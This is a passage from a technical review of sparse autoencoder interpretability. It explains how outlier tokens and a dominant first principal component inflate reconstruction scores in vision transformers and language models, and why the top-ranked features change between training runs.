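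One recent result seems to contradict the register experiment. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) also replaced registers with means, in the Small DINOv2 model. Replacing one register changed almost nothing, but replacing a second lowered the representation's similarity to the original to about 0.5. Sun and colleagues replaced all four registers in a model of the same size and lost 0.2 points of accuracy. These results could both hold, because a representation can change a lot without changing the predicted category. The choice of mean may also matter, since a single average over all registers would erase the constant differences between them, while a separate average for each register would preserve them.

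Varma and colleagues also trained an SAE on high-norm patches and found that removing its five most active features lowered the similarity by only 0.31%. This is weak evidence that outliers are unimportant, because the selected patches may be ordinary tokens. The researchers chose the top 2.37% by norm after layer 8 of DINOv2-S, a model that has no outliers at its output.

A weaker version of the storage idea is compatible with the constant, because a token can contain information about the image even if its main effect on the network is the same every time. Suppose an outlier has a norm of 10, where ordinary tokens have a norm of 1, and is the sum of a constant part and a perpendicular, image-dependent part of norm 1. The constant part supplies 99% of the squared norm. Normalisation shrinks the image-dependent part to a tenth of its usual size before the next block receives it, but a classifier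 trained on the raw token can still read it.

### A way to do nothing

A constant could be useful because attention weights must sum to one, even when a head has nothing relevant to attend to. In that case, a sink with a small value vector lets the head add almost nothing. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in the language model Gemma 7B that responds when the previous token is an apostrophe and otherwise attends to the start token, whose value vector is the smallest.

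They argue that attention sinks exist to prevent over-mixing. Every attention layer averages information across tokens, and after enough layers the tokens could become too similar to be useful. In Gemma 7B, changing one word ("greatest" to "best") altered the other tokens' representations much more when they removed the start token. Larger models also have more sinks. In LLaMA 3.1, 46% of heads had a strong sink in the 8-billion-parameter version and 78% in the 405-billion-parameter version.

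The word-change test is confounded because removing the start token can damage a model in other ways. Removing it from one of Barbero and colleagues' own small models, which always had a start token in training, raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56.

Studies also disagree about whether training on longer texts produces more sinks. Barbero and colleagues found almost no sinks in small models trained on texts of 128 tokens and many more in models trained on longer ones, as their argument predicts. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models and found sinks in 42% to 46% of heads at maximum lengths of both 256 and 4,096 tokens. When they counted only predictions with at least 1,024 tokens of context, the share fell to 13% with no loss in performance. If sinks were necessary to prevent over-mixing in long texts, this model should have needed them most. Sinks may still reduce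 mixing in models that have them, but this result counts against the claim that long contexts require them.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues think sinks work as an adjustable switch. When they gave each head an explicit gate that depends on the current token, the share of heads with sinks fell from 46.0% to 6.4% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 186, while performance stayed the same. A gate with a fixed setting left sinks in 41.3% of heads. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes another experiment in which a context-dependent scaling factor kept sinks from forming.

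The equation for the extra key and value allows both a fixed bias and an adjustable switch, because the vector $v'$ is constant while the weight on it depends on each token's query. Sun and colleagues trained a small GPT-2 with such extra keys and values from the start, and it performed as well as the standard model without developing massive activations.

A model can therefore learn to work without these signals if its architecture offers a substitute during training, but a trained model depends on them. Shi, Wang and colleagues found that partly weakening the sinks in a trained language model can still help slightly, with accuracy on one knowledge test rising from 53.8% to 54.3%. All of this evidence on over-mixing and gating comes from language models. In a vision transformer, every token can attend to every other, so the first token isn't the only one available to all the others. The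 number of tokens is also usually fixed, so the arguments about text length don't carry over directly.

### Background patches as a shortcut

Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, look for the cause in how vision transformers learn. A label or caption describes a whole image without identifying which patches matter. Since attention connects all patches and most are usually background, the model can spread information about the object into background patches and build its summary from those. They call this lazy aggregation.

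Their main measure is how often the patch most similar to the CLS token lies inside the box around the labelled object. This happened in 42.7% of images for a standard ViT and 68.4% for a ResNet, an older type of network without attention. Adding registers removed the high norms but left the score at 41.5%. DINO, which has no high-norm tokens at its output, scored only 45.3%, so the preference for background can exist without outliers. The score was also low from the start of training, whereas the outliers in DINOv2-g appeared only a third of the way through.

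Two further experiments support the role of attention across the whole image. Restricting every layer of a small ViT to local windows raised the score from 50.1% to 59.8% but lowered classification accuracy from 72.3% to 63.9%. In a standard ViT, masking the half of the patches most similar to the CLS token did not reduce accuracy. The model can therefore do without the pixels in those patches, but it may still need outlier tokens, because other patches can become outliers in the masked image.

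The proposed remedy, LaSt-ViT, builds the CLS summary during training by averaging, for each coordinate, only the patches whose values change least under a smoothing filter. It raised the standard ViT's score to 55.1% and also removed the high norms.

This result makes it plausible that the shortcut contributes to outliers, but LaSt-ViT also changes how the model forms its summary of the image, and that change could itself remove the high norms. The shortcut explanation is compatible with the constant-signal one because it addresses why background patches take on information about the whole image, while the constant-signal explanation addresses what later layers need from the few patches with extreme norms. If the shortcut explanation is correct, though, moving the outliers into registers would not make the remaining patch tokens purely local.

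### What this means for a dictionary

An SAE trained on these activations receives a signal that is nearly the same every time it occurs. Sun and colleagues found that massive activations in CLIP and DINOv2 stay close to their mean values across images. A few tokens that are far from the rest in a shared direction would also explain why PC1 dominates the variance in DINOv2-base.

The SAE's learned offset $b$ can't supply this signal, because $b$ is the same for every token and the signal occurs in only a few. The dictionary therefore needs at least one feature for it, and that feature mostly indicates that a token is an outlier, not what the image shows. Leaving the signal out of the dictionary is no better. If the reconstructions then replace the original activations inside the network, the effect is close to zeroing the massive activations, and the results will reflect that damage more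 than the features.

Because a constant was enough to restore accuracy, a correction can remove the shared direction from the SAE's training data if it adds that direction back at the right tokens before the activations return to the network. But deleting whole outlier tokens from the training data also removes their image-dependent part, which can be as large as an ordinary token's entire vector.

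## Measuring how much outlier tokens inflate a reconstruction score

An SAE can explain almost 99% of the variance in a vision transformer's patch tokens and still miss a third of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1). How much PC1 inflates the score depends mainly on its share of the total variance.

### How much a long token counts

At the same relative error, a token with ten times the norm of another adds 100 times as much squared error. If 2% of tokens have ten times the usual norm, the two outliers in every 100 tokens contribute 2 × 10² = 200 to the total squared norm and the other 98 tokens contribute 98. The outliers therefore account for 200/298, or about 67%, of the total. At 57 times the usual norm, they would account for 98.5%. The 98.5% is only an illustration, because 57 was the ratio for the single longest patch in DINOv2-base and the 2% comes from a larger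 model. Variance is measured from the mean token instead of from zero, but with so few outliers this changes the shares very little.

If an SAE reconstructs the outliers perfectly but leaves 30% of every ordinary token's squared norm unexplained, its FVU is about 0.10 in the first case and 0.0045 in the second, although it reconstructs ordinary tokens equally poorly in both.

The training loss weights tokens in the same way. For an outlier with ten times the usual norm, lowering the relative squared error from 2% to 1% reduces the loss as much as lowering an ordinary token's from 100% to 0%. Training therefore favours the outliers, which are also easy to reconstruct because much of their signal is constant.

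### Splitting the score along PC1

To find out how well an SAE reconstructs everything else, we can split its FVU into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. Let $v$ be the PC1 direction, with length 1, and let $e = x - \hat{x}$ be the error on one token. The error has a component $v \cdot e$ along PC1 and a perpendicular remainder $e_\perp$, so by Pythagoras

$$\|e\|^2 = (v \cdot e)^2 + \|e_\perp\|^2$$

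The token's squared distance from the mean splits in the same way. Averaging over all tokens gives an error $E_1$ and a variance $V_1$ along PC1, and an error $E_\perp$ and a variance $V_\perp$ outside it. With $w = V_1/(V_1 + V_\perp)$ for PC1's share of the variance, the FVU becomes

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{E_1 + E_\perp}{V_1 + V_\perp} = w\,\frac{E_1}{V_1} + (1 - w)\,\frac{E_\perp}{V_\perp}$$

The last fraction is the content FVU. The total is therefore a weighted average of the FVU along PC1 and the content FVU, and when $w$ is close to 1 the content FVU has almost no weight. If the SAE reconstructs PC1 nearly perfectly, the first term vanishes and

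$$\text{content FVU} \approx \frac{\text{total FVU}}{1 - w}$$

Delisle and Tan derived this split and found the approximation accurate to within 0.2% in nine language models, where errors along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of the total error. The first term can't be negative, so the right-hand side is also an upper limit on the content FVU, even for an SAE that reconstructs PC1 badly.

The factor $1/(1-w)$ is 2 when PC1 holds half of the variance, 10 at 90%, 100 at 99% and 1,000 at 99.9%.

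### The experiment on DINOv2-base

Delisle and Tan trained BatchTopK SAEs on the patch tokens of DINOv2-base after the ninth layer. The SAEs had 6,144 features, of which 32 were active per token on average. They were trained on 512 CIFAR-100 images and tested on another 128. PC1 held 96.19% of the variance, which gives a factor of 1/0.0381, or about 26. Averaged over three training seeds, the total FVU was 0.0131 and the content FVU was 0.343, so the SAEs explained 98.7% of the total variance but only about 66% of the variance outside PC1. In the version of the model with trained registers, where PC1 holds about 4% of the variance, the two scores are nearly equal.

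The factor of 26 and the content FVU of 0.343 don't generalise equally well. The factor depends on the activations and hardly at all on the SAE, provided that the SAE reconstructs PC1 well, so it would have been about the same with a larger dictionary or longer training. But it is sensitive to the choice of images. If a different set of photographs moved PC1's share by one percentage point, the factor would be 21 or 36. The results varied little between seeds (±0.002 for the content FVU), but all three runs used the same images, so this spread doesn't measure the effect of choosing others.

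The content FVU of 0.343 depends much more on how the SAE was trained. Over 10,000 training steps of 4,096 tokens each, the SAE saw every patch token from the 512 images about 310 times. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026) suggests that this much repetition worsens reconstruction. When a dictionary of about 16,000 features was trained on 128 million tokens in total, using 128 million distinct activations instead of 1 million raised the explained variance from 0.58 to 0.64. A DINOv2-base SAE trained on more varied images would probably have a lower content FVU. The experiment is good evidence that a total score can hide a large error in this model, but we can't infer much from it about how large the error would be in a well-trained dictionary.

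### The same effect in language models

The most extreme case is a language model, Qwen-2.5-7B. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active features on the middle layer of several models, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text, and scored them on 200,000 tokens of held-out text. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but only 67% of the variance outside the first principal component.

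| Model | PC1's share | Total FVU | Content FVU | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 0.0667 | 0.217 | 3.3 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.0086 | 0.227 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.0083 | 0.255 | 31 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.0044 | 0.141 | 32 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.89% | 0.00037 | 0.330 | 890 |

This inflation distorts comparisons between models most. The Qwen SAEs look 180 times better than the Gemma-2-9B SAEs by total FVU, but they have the worst content FVU of the nine language models. Comparisons between layers of one model can also mislead, because PC1's share of the variance changes from layer to layer.

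Two SAEs trained on the same activations are easier to compare. When Delisle and Tan doubled the width of a GPT-2 dictionary, the total FVU fell from 0.0068 to 0.0059 and the content FVU from 0.149 to 0.131. Both fell by about 12%, although the drop in total FVU looks negligible. But the comparison works only while both SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly. In the DINOv2-base experiment, an error of just 1% along PC1 would have raised the total FVU from 0.013 to 0.023 without changing the content FVU, so the SAE with the better total FVU doesn't necessarily have the better content FVU.

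### Scoring outliers and other tokens separately

Scoring the outliers separately also shows the effect. Ro and colleagues measured FVU for BatchTopK SAEs on twelve vision transformers, using ImageNet's validation images, and in every model it was lower for outliers than for all tokens. They also measured the cosine similarity between each token and its reconstruction. Cosine ignores length, so every token counts equally in the average. If a token's cosine with its reconstruction is $c$, the SAE leaves at least $1 - c^2$ of the token's squared norm unexplained. The table gives this value for the average cosine, as a rough figure for a typical token.

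| Model | FVU, all tokens | FVU, outliers | Average cosine, all tokens | Error implied by cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-base | 0.039 | 0.001 | 0.911 | 0.17 |
| DINOv2-g | 0.062 | 0.002 | 0.912 | 0.17 |
| SigLIP2-base | 0.030 | 0.001 | 0.948 | 0.10 |
| CLIP B/16 | 0.099 | 0.021 | 0.923 | 0.15 |
| CLIP L/14 | 0.176 | 0.042 | 0.873 | 0.24 |
| DeiT3-base | 0.215 | 0.101 | 0.900 | 0.19 |

In DINOv2-g, the implied error is 2.7 times the FVU, which is close to the ratio expected from the norms alone. If 2.37% of tokens have ten times the usual norm, they hold about 71% of the total squared norm, which gives a factor of 3.4. In DeiT3-base, the implied error and the FVU roughly agree, so the score shows little sign of inflation. The comparison is approximate because cosine is measured from zero, so a large mean shared by all tokens would raise it. The FVU for outliers also depends on whether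 their variance is measured from their own mean or from the mean of all tokens, which Ro and colleagues do not specify.

Ro and colleagues' SAE on DINOv2-base had four times as many features as Delisle and Tan's SAE on the same model and was trained on ImageNet instead of 512 small images, but its total FVU was three times as high (0.039 against 0.013). The two SAEs use different layers, and the most likely explanation for the gap is that outliers hold more of the variance in Delisle and Tan's data.

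The outliers in the twelve models used fewer features than other tokens, even though BatchTopK can favour tokens with large activations. DINOv2-base outliers used 7 features on average, compared with 29 for all tokens. A few features seem to be enough for a nearly constant signal.

Excluding outliers from the evaluation is simpler than calculating a content FVU, but it doesn't always give a similar result. Delisle and Tan rescored their standard SAEs on only tokens with norms below ten times the median. For GPT-2, the total FVU rose from 0.004 to 0.094, fairly close to the content FVU of 0.136 on the same tokens. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it rose from 0.0004 to only 0.014, while the content FVU was 0.278. PC1 therefore still accounted for about 95% of the variance among the tokens that passed the filter.

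Outliers can also make a score look worse than it should. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) uses SAEs that reconstruct massive-activation tokens badly. In the language model Qwen3-8B, these few tokens accounted for most of the error, so the paper excludes any token whose squared norm is more than 20 times the median. In its other models, the exclusion changed the explained variance by less than 0.03.

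Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, report a more puzzling case, also in Qwen3-8B. Their standard SAE explained 77% of the variance overall, but it scored −184 on the quarter of tokens with the largest norms, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than predicting the mean. Its reconstructions of those tokens were 9.5 times too long. If both scores used the same tokens and the same kind of average, errors that large on a quarter of the tokens would make the overall score strongly negative, so the overall score must weight the tokens differently or leave some out. Naihin and Stambler say they computed the overall score per token and then aggregated, which could explain the difference.

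### Checking a published score

Measuring the inflation starts with establishing which tokens the score covers. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for language-model SAEs, excludes start, end and padding tokens from all its evaluations, which removes many of the outliers in models that have them at the start token. For a vision transformer, the score may cover patches, the CLS token, registers or a mixture. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) labels one table of scores "all patches", whereas *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) trains each SAE on patch, CLS and register tokens together. Registers can make the patch tokens more uniform, but if the registers have large norms, including them in the score inflates it again.

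Outlier tokens may have inflated a score in one comparison by Varma and colleagues. Of their four DINOv2-small SAEs, the one trained on patches and registers together had the highest explained variance, at 0.809. They suggest that including registers makes the activations easier to model. But the SAE for the model without registers had the highest cosine similarity, and a few high-norm register tokens could also explain why different SAEs led on the two metrics.

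Normalisation can also affect the score. Dividing all activations by one constant, as Varma and colleagues did for each set of tokens, leaves the FVU unchanged because the constant cancels. Dividing each token by its own norm gives all tokens similar weight, and the effect can be large. For one released GPT-2 dictionary, Delisle and Tan measured a ratio of content FVU to total FVU of 10.9 on the raw activations and 1.03 on normalised ones. The score depends on the formula too. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* defines "explained variance" as a share of the squared norm, measured from zero, so an SAE gets credit for reproducing the mean token.

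The last item is $w$, PC1's share of the variance, for the same layer and tokens as the score. Dividing the total FVU by $1 - w$ gives the upper limit on the content FVU. If a paper doesn't report the share, anyone with the model can estimate it from a sample of activations. Delisle and Tan used 50,000 activations for their language models. In a vision transformer, the sample should come from many images, because patches from the same image resemble each other.

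When only the published table is available, the average cosine similarity gives a rough check on whether outliers inflate the score. For a CLIP B/32 SAE at layer 9, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* reports an explained variance of 0.83 and a cosine similarity of 0.906. The FVU is therefore 0.17, close to the error of 0.18 implied by the cosine (1 − 0.906²), so there is little sign that outliers inflate this score.

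### What content FVU can miss

PC1 may contain more than the outlier signal. In the language model Pythia-1.4B, Delisle and Tan found that a token's position along PC1 had a correlation above 0.999 with its norm. But its distance from the mean along PC1 also had a rank correlation of about 0.54 with how common the token was in the training data. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear model could use the full activations to predict 55% of the variation in how surprising the next token was, but only 19% after they removed PC1. Removing PC1 can therefore discard useful information along with the outlier signal. They tested only language models, so how much image information PC1 carries in DINOv2-base is unknown.

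Qwen-2.5-7B also depends on PC1 itself. Setting every token's PC1 component to its average raised the model's loss from 2.58 to 8.44. Content FVU doesn't measure errors along PC1, so it should supplement the FVU along PC1.

Conversely, outlier tokens still contribute to the score after PC1 is projected out, and their contribution can still be large. By Delisle and Tan's figures for Qwen-2.5-7B, the 1.9% of tokens with the largest norms account for about a quarter of the squared error outside PC1. In GPT-2, the 1.4% with the largest norms account for less than 1%. If a model has two groups of outliers with different directions, one projection also leaves the second group's signal in place. The second principal component would then hold a large share of the remaining variance. In the middle of Pythia-160M, that share is only about 9%, so one projection is enough there.

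Even an accurate reconstruction of everything outside PC1 would not guarantee meaningful features. *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) trained several variants of a new dictionary-learning method on CLIP B/16, using CLS and patch tokens together. One variant explained 92% of the variance, but 5,564 of its 12,288 features were near-duplicates of others. On the language model Pythia-160M, the same variant also explained 92% and had 3,191 near-duplicates, while the full method explained 93% and had none. Similarly, Naihin and Stambler found that two kinds of SAE each explained 77% of the variance in Qwen3-8B, but classifiers using the single best feature for each task averaged 67% accuracy with one kind and 81% with the other.

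## Why the highest-ranked features change from one training run to the next

A dictionary can have thousands of features, so researchers often rank them and study only the top ones. They commonly rank features by ablation, where they set one feature's activation to zero, pass the altered reconstruction through the rest of the network, and measure how much worse the output becomes. In several language models, retraining the same SAE from another random seed produces almost entirely different top features, mainly because many different sets of features can reconstruct PC1 equally well.

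### The top 50 in ten language models

Delisle and Tan trained their TopK SAEs from several random seeds on each of ten language models. They ranked the live features by how much ablating each one raised the model's next-token loss. A feature counts as shared between two runs if its direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with some direction in the other run's dictionary.

In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected among 50 features drawn at random from the same dictionary. The table gives sharing rates for six of the models.

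| Model | PC1's share of variance | Whole dictionary | Top 10 | Top 50 | Top 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 47.8% | 10.0% | 6.0% | 62.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 46.6% | 10.0% | 5.5% | 60.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 66.2% | 67.5% | 39.5% | 73.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 62.9% | 20.0% | 6.0% | 69.4% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 58.1% | 100.0% | 87.0% | 81.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 58.1% | 97.5% | 92.0% | 84.4% |

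In seven of the ten models, the top 50 features were less reproducible than the dictionary as a whole. The problem affects only roughly the top 150 features. Across all live features, more important features were slightly more likely to recur, with rank correlations between 0.11 and 0.19. But people use the top of the list, for example to trace how a model computes an answer or to look for features that a classifier should not rely on.

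### Two features in place of one

The simplest case is a token that consists only of a PC1 component, $x = a v$, where $v$ is the PC1 direction with length 1 and $a$ is positive. A single feature with direction $v$ and activation $a$ reconstructs it exactly. So does a pair of features at an angle $\theta$ on either side of $v$:

$$d_+ = \cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u, \qquad d_- = \cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u$$

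Here $u$ is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to $v$. When we add the two features, the $u$ parts cancel and $2\cos\theta\, v$ remains. If both features have the activation $a/(2\cos\theta)$, the reconstruction is therefore

$$\hat{x} = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\,(d_+ + d_-) = a v$$

An encoder can compute the right activation for every positive $a$ by taking the inner product of the token with $v/(2\cos\theta)$. The reconstruction is exact for any $\theta$ between 0° and 90° and any choice of $u$, so infinitely many pairs work. TopK only limits how many features are active, and two is well within that limit, so the training loss is the same for every pair. Delisle and Tan's proof also covers negative $a$, for which the dictionary must also contain the two opposite directions.

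Two training runs can easily end up with different pairs. If their $u$ directions are perpendicular, any feature from one pair has a cosine of $\cos^2\theta$ with any feature from the other. This is below the 0.7 needed for a match unless the features lie within about 33° of PC1.

The same construction explains why such features rank so high. If $a = 10$ and $\cos^2\theta = 0.1$, each feature lies about 72° from PC1 and has an activation of about 15.8. The two features contribute $5v + 15u$ and $5v - 15u$.

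| Features removed | Reconstruction | Squared error | Part of the error outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $10v$ | 0 | 0 |
| $d_+$ only | $5v - 15u$ | 250 | 225 |
| Both | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Removing one feature causes 2.5 times as much error as removing both, because it leaves a component of length 15 uncancelled. At $\cos^2\theta = 0.01$, removing one feature would give an error of 2,500, although the feature still supplies only half of the PC1 component. A feature can therefore have a large ablation effect because removing it breaks a cancellation, even if the network doesn't use the feature's own direction.

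Real dictionaries show the same pattern. For Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan split each top-50 feature's contribution into a part along PC1 and a part outside it. When they removed the parts outside PC1 one feature at a time, the increases in loss added up to 5.07. Removing all 50 at once raised the loss by only 1.98, so most of the damage from removing single features disappears when the other features are removed too. For the parts along PC1, the increases added up to 0.28 one at a time, but removing all 50 at once raised the loss by 4.43.

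In GPT-2, removing only the part of each feature outside PC1 did 97.5% as much harm as removing the whole feature. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an ordinary feature lies almost entirely outside PC1 and would give a similar figure. Gemma-2-9B gave 107% even though its top features are reproducible. A more direct test is to add up the squared lengths of these outside parts and divide by the squared length of their sum. The ratio is high when the parts cancel each other. For the features most aligned with PC1, Delisle and Tan found ratios from 1.9 in Gemma-2-9B to 457 in Qwen-2.5-7B, compared with 0.9 to 1.0 for random sets of features.

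### Tiles and canonical features

Delisle and Tan define a feature's PC1 alignment as the squared cosine between its direction and PC1, so both features in the example have an alignment of 0.1. In the ten models, features fell into three groups:

- **Ordinary features**, with an alignment below 0.01, make up nearly the whole dictionary. They recur about as often as the dictionary-wide average.
- **Tiles** are partly aligned with PC1 and reconstruct it jointly. Each model has 38 to 106 of them, and at most 2.6% recur in another run. Their range of alignment starts at 0.01 in three models and at 0.03 in the other seven.
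- **Canonical features** have an alignment of at least 0.6. Four dictionaries had one, Gemma-2-2B had two and the other five had none. Where they exist, they recur in every run.

Tiles are about 1% of live features, but their share of the total ablation harm is 2 to 66 times as large as their share of the dictionary. They are also hard to interpret. In one test on GPT-2, a language model described each of the 100 top-ranked features from examples, and a second model used the descriptions to predict where the features would be active. Its predictions scored 0.47, where 0.5 is chance, compared with 0.75 for 100 random features. When the two models swapped roles, the gap was much smaller, with 0.67 for the top-ranked features and 0.71 for the random ones.

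On tokens with massive activations, nearly all active features are tiles. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 active features on these tokens had a PC1 alignment of at least 0.01. On ordinary tokens, the count was about 3 in GPT-2, 1 in Pythia-1.4B and 27 in Qwen-2.5-7B. A single aligned feature could supply the same signal on a massive-activation token, leaving 63 to represent whatever else the token contains.

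A larger dictionary doesn't help. In GPT-2, both halving and doubling the number of features left the median number of tiles between 64 and 66. Reducing the budget from 64 active features to 32 lowered the median to 35, which suggests that TopK fills the available places on an outlier token with tiles because doing so carries no penalty. However, raising the budget to 128 increased the median only to about 70.

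### Whether outliers take budget from other tokens

TopK selects features separately for each token, so an outlier can waste only its own slots. BatchTopK ranks activations across a whole batch, so the large activations of tiles could also displace features of other tokens. *Distribution-Aware Feature Selection for SAEs* (Oozeer, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes a general risk of this kind, an "activation lottery" in which rare features with large activations crowd out smaller but more informative ones. We can only infer that outlier tokens do this to other tokens, because Delisle and Tan's count of 63 comes from TopK SAEs and they did not report a count by token type for BatchTopK.

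Other tokens would probably lose only a modest share of their features anyway. Suppose 2% of tokens are outliers, the average budget is 32 features per token, and each outlier takes 200. In every 100 tokens, the two outliers then take 400 of the 3,200 available places, which leaves about 28.6 for each of the other 98.

In the available counts from vision transformers, however, outliers used fewer features than other tokens in all of Ro and colleagues' BatchTopK SAEs. Those counts describe the SAEs after training, so they don't rule out that outliers take more of the budget early in training.

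### Charging for large activations

If tiles arise because TopK doesn't penalize large activations, adding a penalty should make the top features reproducible. In the example, one aligned feature needs an activation of 10, while the pair needs 31.6 in total, so an L1 penalty on the sum of the activations favours the aligned feature. More generally, when all feature directions have length 1, the sum of activations is at least the length of the vector they reconstruct. The two are equal only if every active feature points exactly along the vector.

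Delisle and Tan added such a penalty, with weight $\beta$, to the TopK loss on GPT-2 and kept the other training settings fixed.

| $\beta$ | Top-50 sharing | Whole-dictionary sharing | Active features per token | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.4% | 45.8% | 64.00 | 0.1394 |
| 0.03 | 14.8% | 47.9% | 63.97 | 0.1389 |
| 0.1 | 52.1% | 51.2% | 63.80 | 0.1387 |
| 0.3 | 94.9% | 57.3% | 63.47 | 0.1387 |

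Reconstruction and sparsity barely changed, so this is good causal evidence that the lack of a penalty on activations produces the instability. PC1 remained spread across many features, although the simple case would suggest that the penalty collapses it onto one. The number of features with an alignment between 0.01 and 0.3 rose from 65 to about 1,307, and they still made up 73% of the top 50. But 72% of them now recurred in other runs, compared with 3% before. For the top 50 features and their best matches, the average cosine between the parts outside PC1 also rose, from 0.165 to 0.831. A real token contains much more than its PC1 component, and the penalty seems to determine how features combine PC1 with the rest.

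In a second experiment, Delisle and Tan changed the initialisation instead of the loss. They initialised one GPT-2 feature along PC1 and then trained all the features as usual. The median number of tiles fell from 65 to 1, and top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 68%. This is more specific evidence than the penalty result that tiling causes the top features to change between runs. However, reconstruction got worse, with content FVU rising from 0.149 to 0.165.

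The right $\beta$ depends on the training set-up. In a separate GPT-2 experiment that also limited the size of the gradients, $\beta = 0.3$ left only 53 live features and a content FVU of 1.00, so the SAE had learned essentially nothing outside PC1. On Pythia-1.4B, $\beta = 0.1$ raised top-50 sharing from 10% to 94% with almost no change in content FVU, but $\beta = 10$ raised content FVU from 0.23 to 0.54. The number of live features and the content FVU are therefore useful checks alongside the sharing rate when adding the penalty.

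### Five kinds of SAE

The type of SAE matters for the same reason. Delisle and Tan tested TopK, BatchTopK, ReLU with an L1 penalty, JumpReLU and Gated SAEs. JumpReLU sets an activation to zero unless it exceeds that feature's own threshold. A Gated SAE computes separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, and applies its sparsity penalty only to the first computation. The table gives top-50 sharing rates.

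| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 33.0% | 32.0% | 47.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11.0% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.0% | 62.0% | 61.0% | 99.0% | 97.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.0% | 14.0% | 12.0% | 86.0% | 98.5% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10.0% | 18.0% | 26.0% | 15.0% | 97.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.0% | 90.0% | 75.0% | 63.0% | 95.0% |

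These rankings considered only the 1,500 features with the largest mean squared activations, so some TopK figures differ from those in the first table.

Only ReLU with L1, which penalises the activations themselves, had reproducible top features in every model. BatchTopK does somewhat better than TopK but has the same weakness. Gated SAEs are erratic. On Pythia-6.9B, raising the penalty weight from 7 to 8 increased top-50 sharing from 15% to 77%. Adding a penalty on the activations of the GPT-2 Gated SAE raised its sharing from 11% to 98% and lowered its content FVU from 0.157 to 0.146.

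ReLU with L1 produces more stable features than TopK but reconstructs activations less accurately. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) compared SAE types on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* and called a feature unstable if it reappeared in at most 5% of other runs. With ReLU and L1, only 0.3% of features were unstable, compared with 9.8% for TopK at a similar sparsity. But ReLU with L1 had an explained variance of 0.833, compared with 0.892 for TopK, which is about 55% more error. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK looks like the better compromise, at least in the models where Delisle and Tan tested it.

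### Where the effect weakens

The two Gemma-2 models, where PC1 held the smallest share of the variance, had highly reproducible top features with all five kinds of SAE. Across the ten models, top-50 sharing was lower where PC1 held more of the variance (correlation −0.93). Models differ in many other ways, so a comparison within one model is more informative. In Pythia-1.4B, PC1 held 93% to 94% of the variance at layers 3 and 12, where top-50 sharing was 14% and 8%. At the final layer, PC1 held only 11%, and top-50 sharing was 96%.

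GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B have nearly the same PC1 share, but their top-50 sharing rates are 5.5% and 39.5%, so PC1's share isn't the only factor. Delisle and Tan attribute Llama's higher rate to its outlier signal being concentrated at the start token. That can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-2's dominant direction also comes from the first position. When they left the first position out of the ranking loss for GPT-2, top-50 sharing rose from 5.5% to 70% without retraining.

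The replacement rule matters as well. A tile is normally active on an outlier token, so zero is an unusual value there. Delisle and Tan therefore also tried replacing activations with values drawn at random from the same feature's activations on other text. They first did this at every token, with zeros included in the draws. They also tried replacing only the positive activations, each with another positive one.

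| Model | Set to zero | Random draw at every token | Random positive draw where active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 4.0% | 83.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.5% | 8.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6.0% | 0.0% | 52.0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 6.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 87.0% | 73.0% | 90.0% |

This is probably because a tile has nearly the same activation on every outlier, so swapping one positive value for another leaves the cancellation almost intact. The swap works less well if the tile is also active on ordinary tokens, because a value drawn from one of those can be far too small. Consistent with this, drawing only from similar positions in the text raised Pythia-1.4B's rate further, to 42.5%. Rankings based on positive draws are therefore more reliable than rankings based on zeroing, but they don't solve the problem in every model.

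Gradient-based rankings, which estimate a feature's effect without removing it, also vary between training runs. In GPT-2, runs shared 7% to 12.5% of their top 50 features under these rankings. In Gemma-2-9B, runs shared 92% when features were ranked by ablation but only 16% when they were ranked by activation times gradient, so the high rate under ablation can't be assumed for other measures of importance. Training without PC1 (PC1 bypass) or leaving PC1-aligned features out of the ranking makes the top features more reproducible in the affected models.

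### Whether dense and unstable features are real

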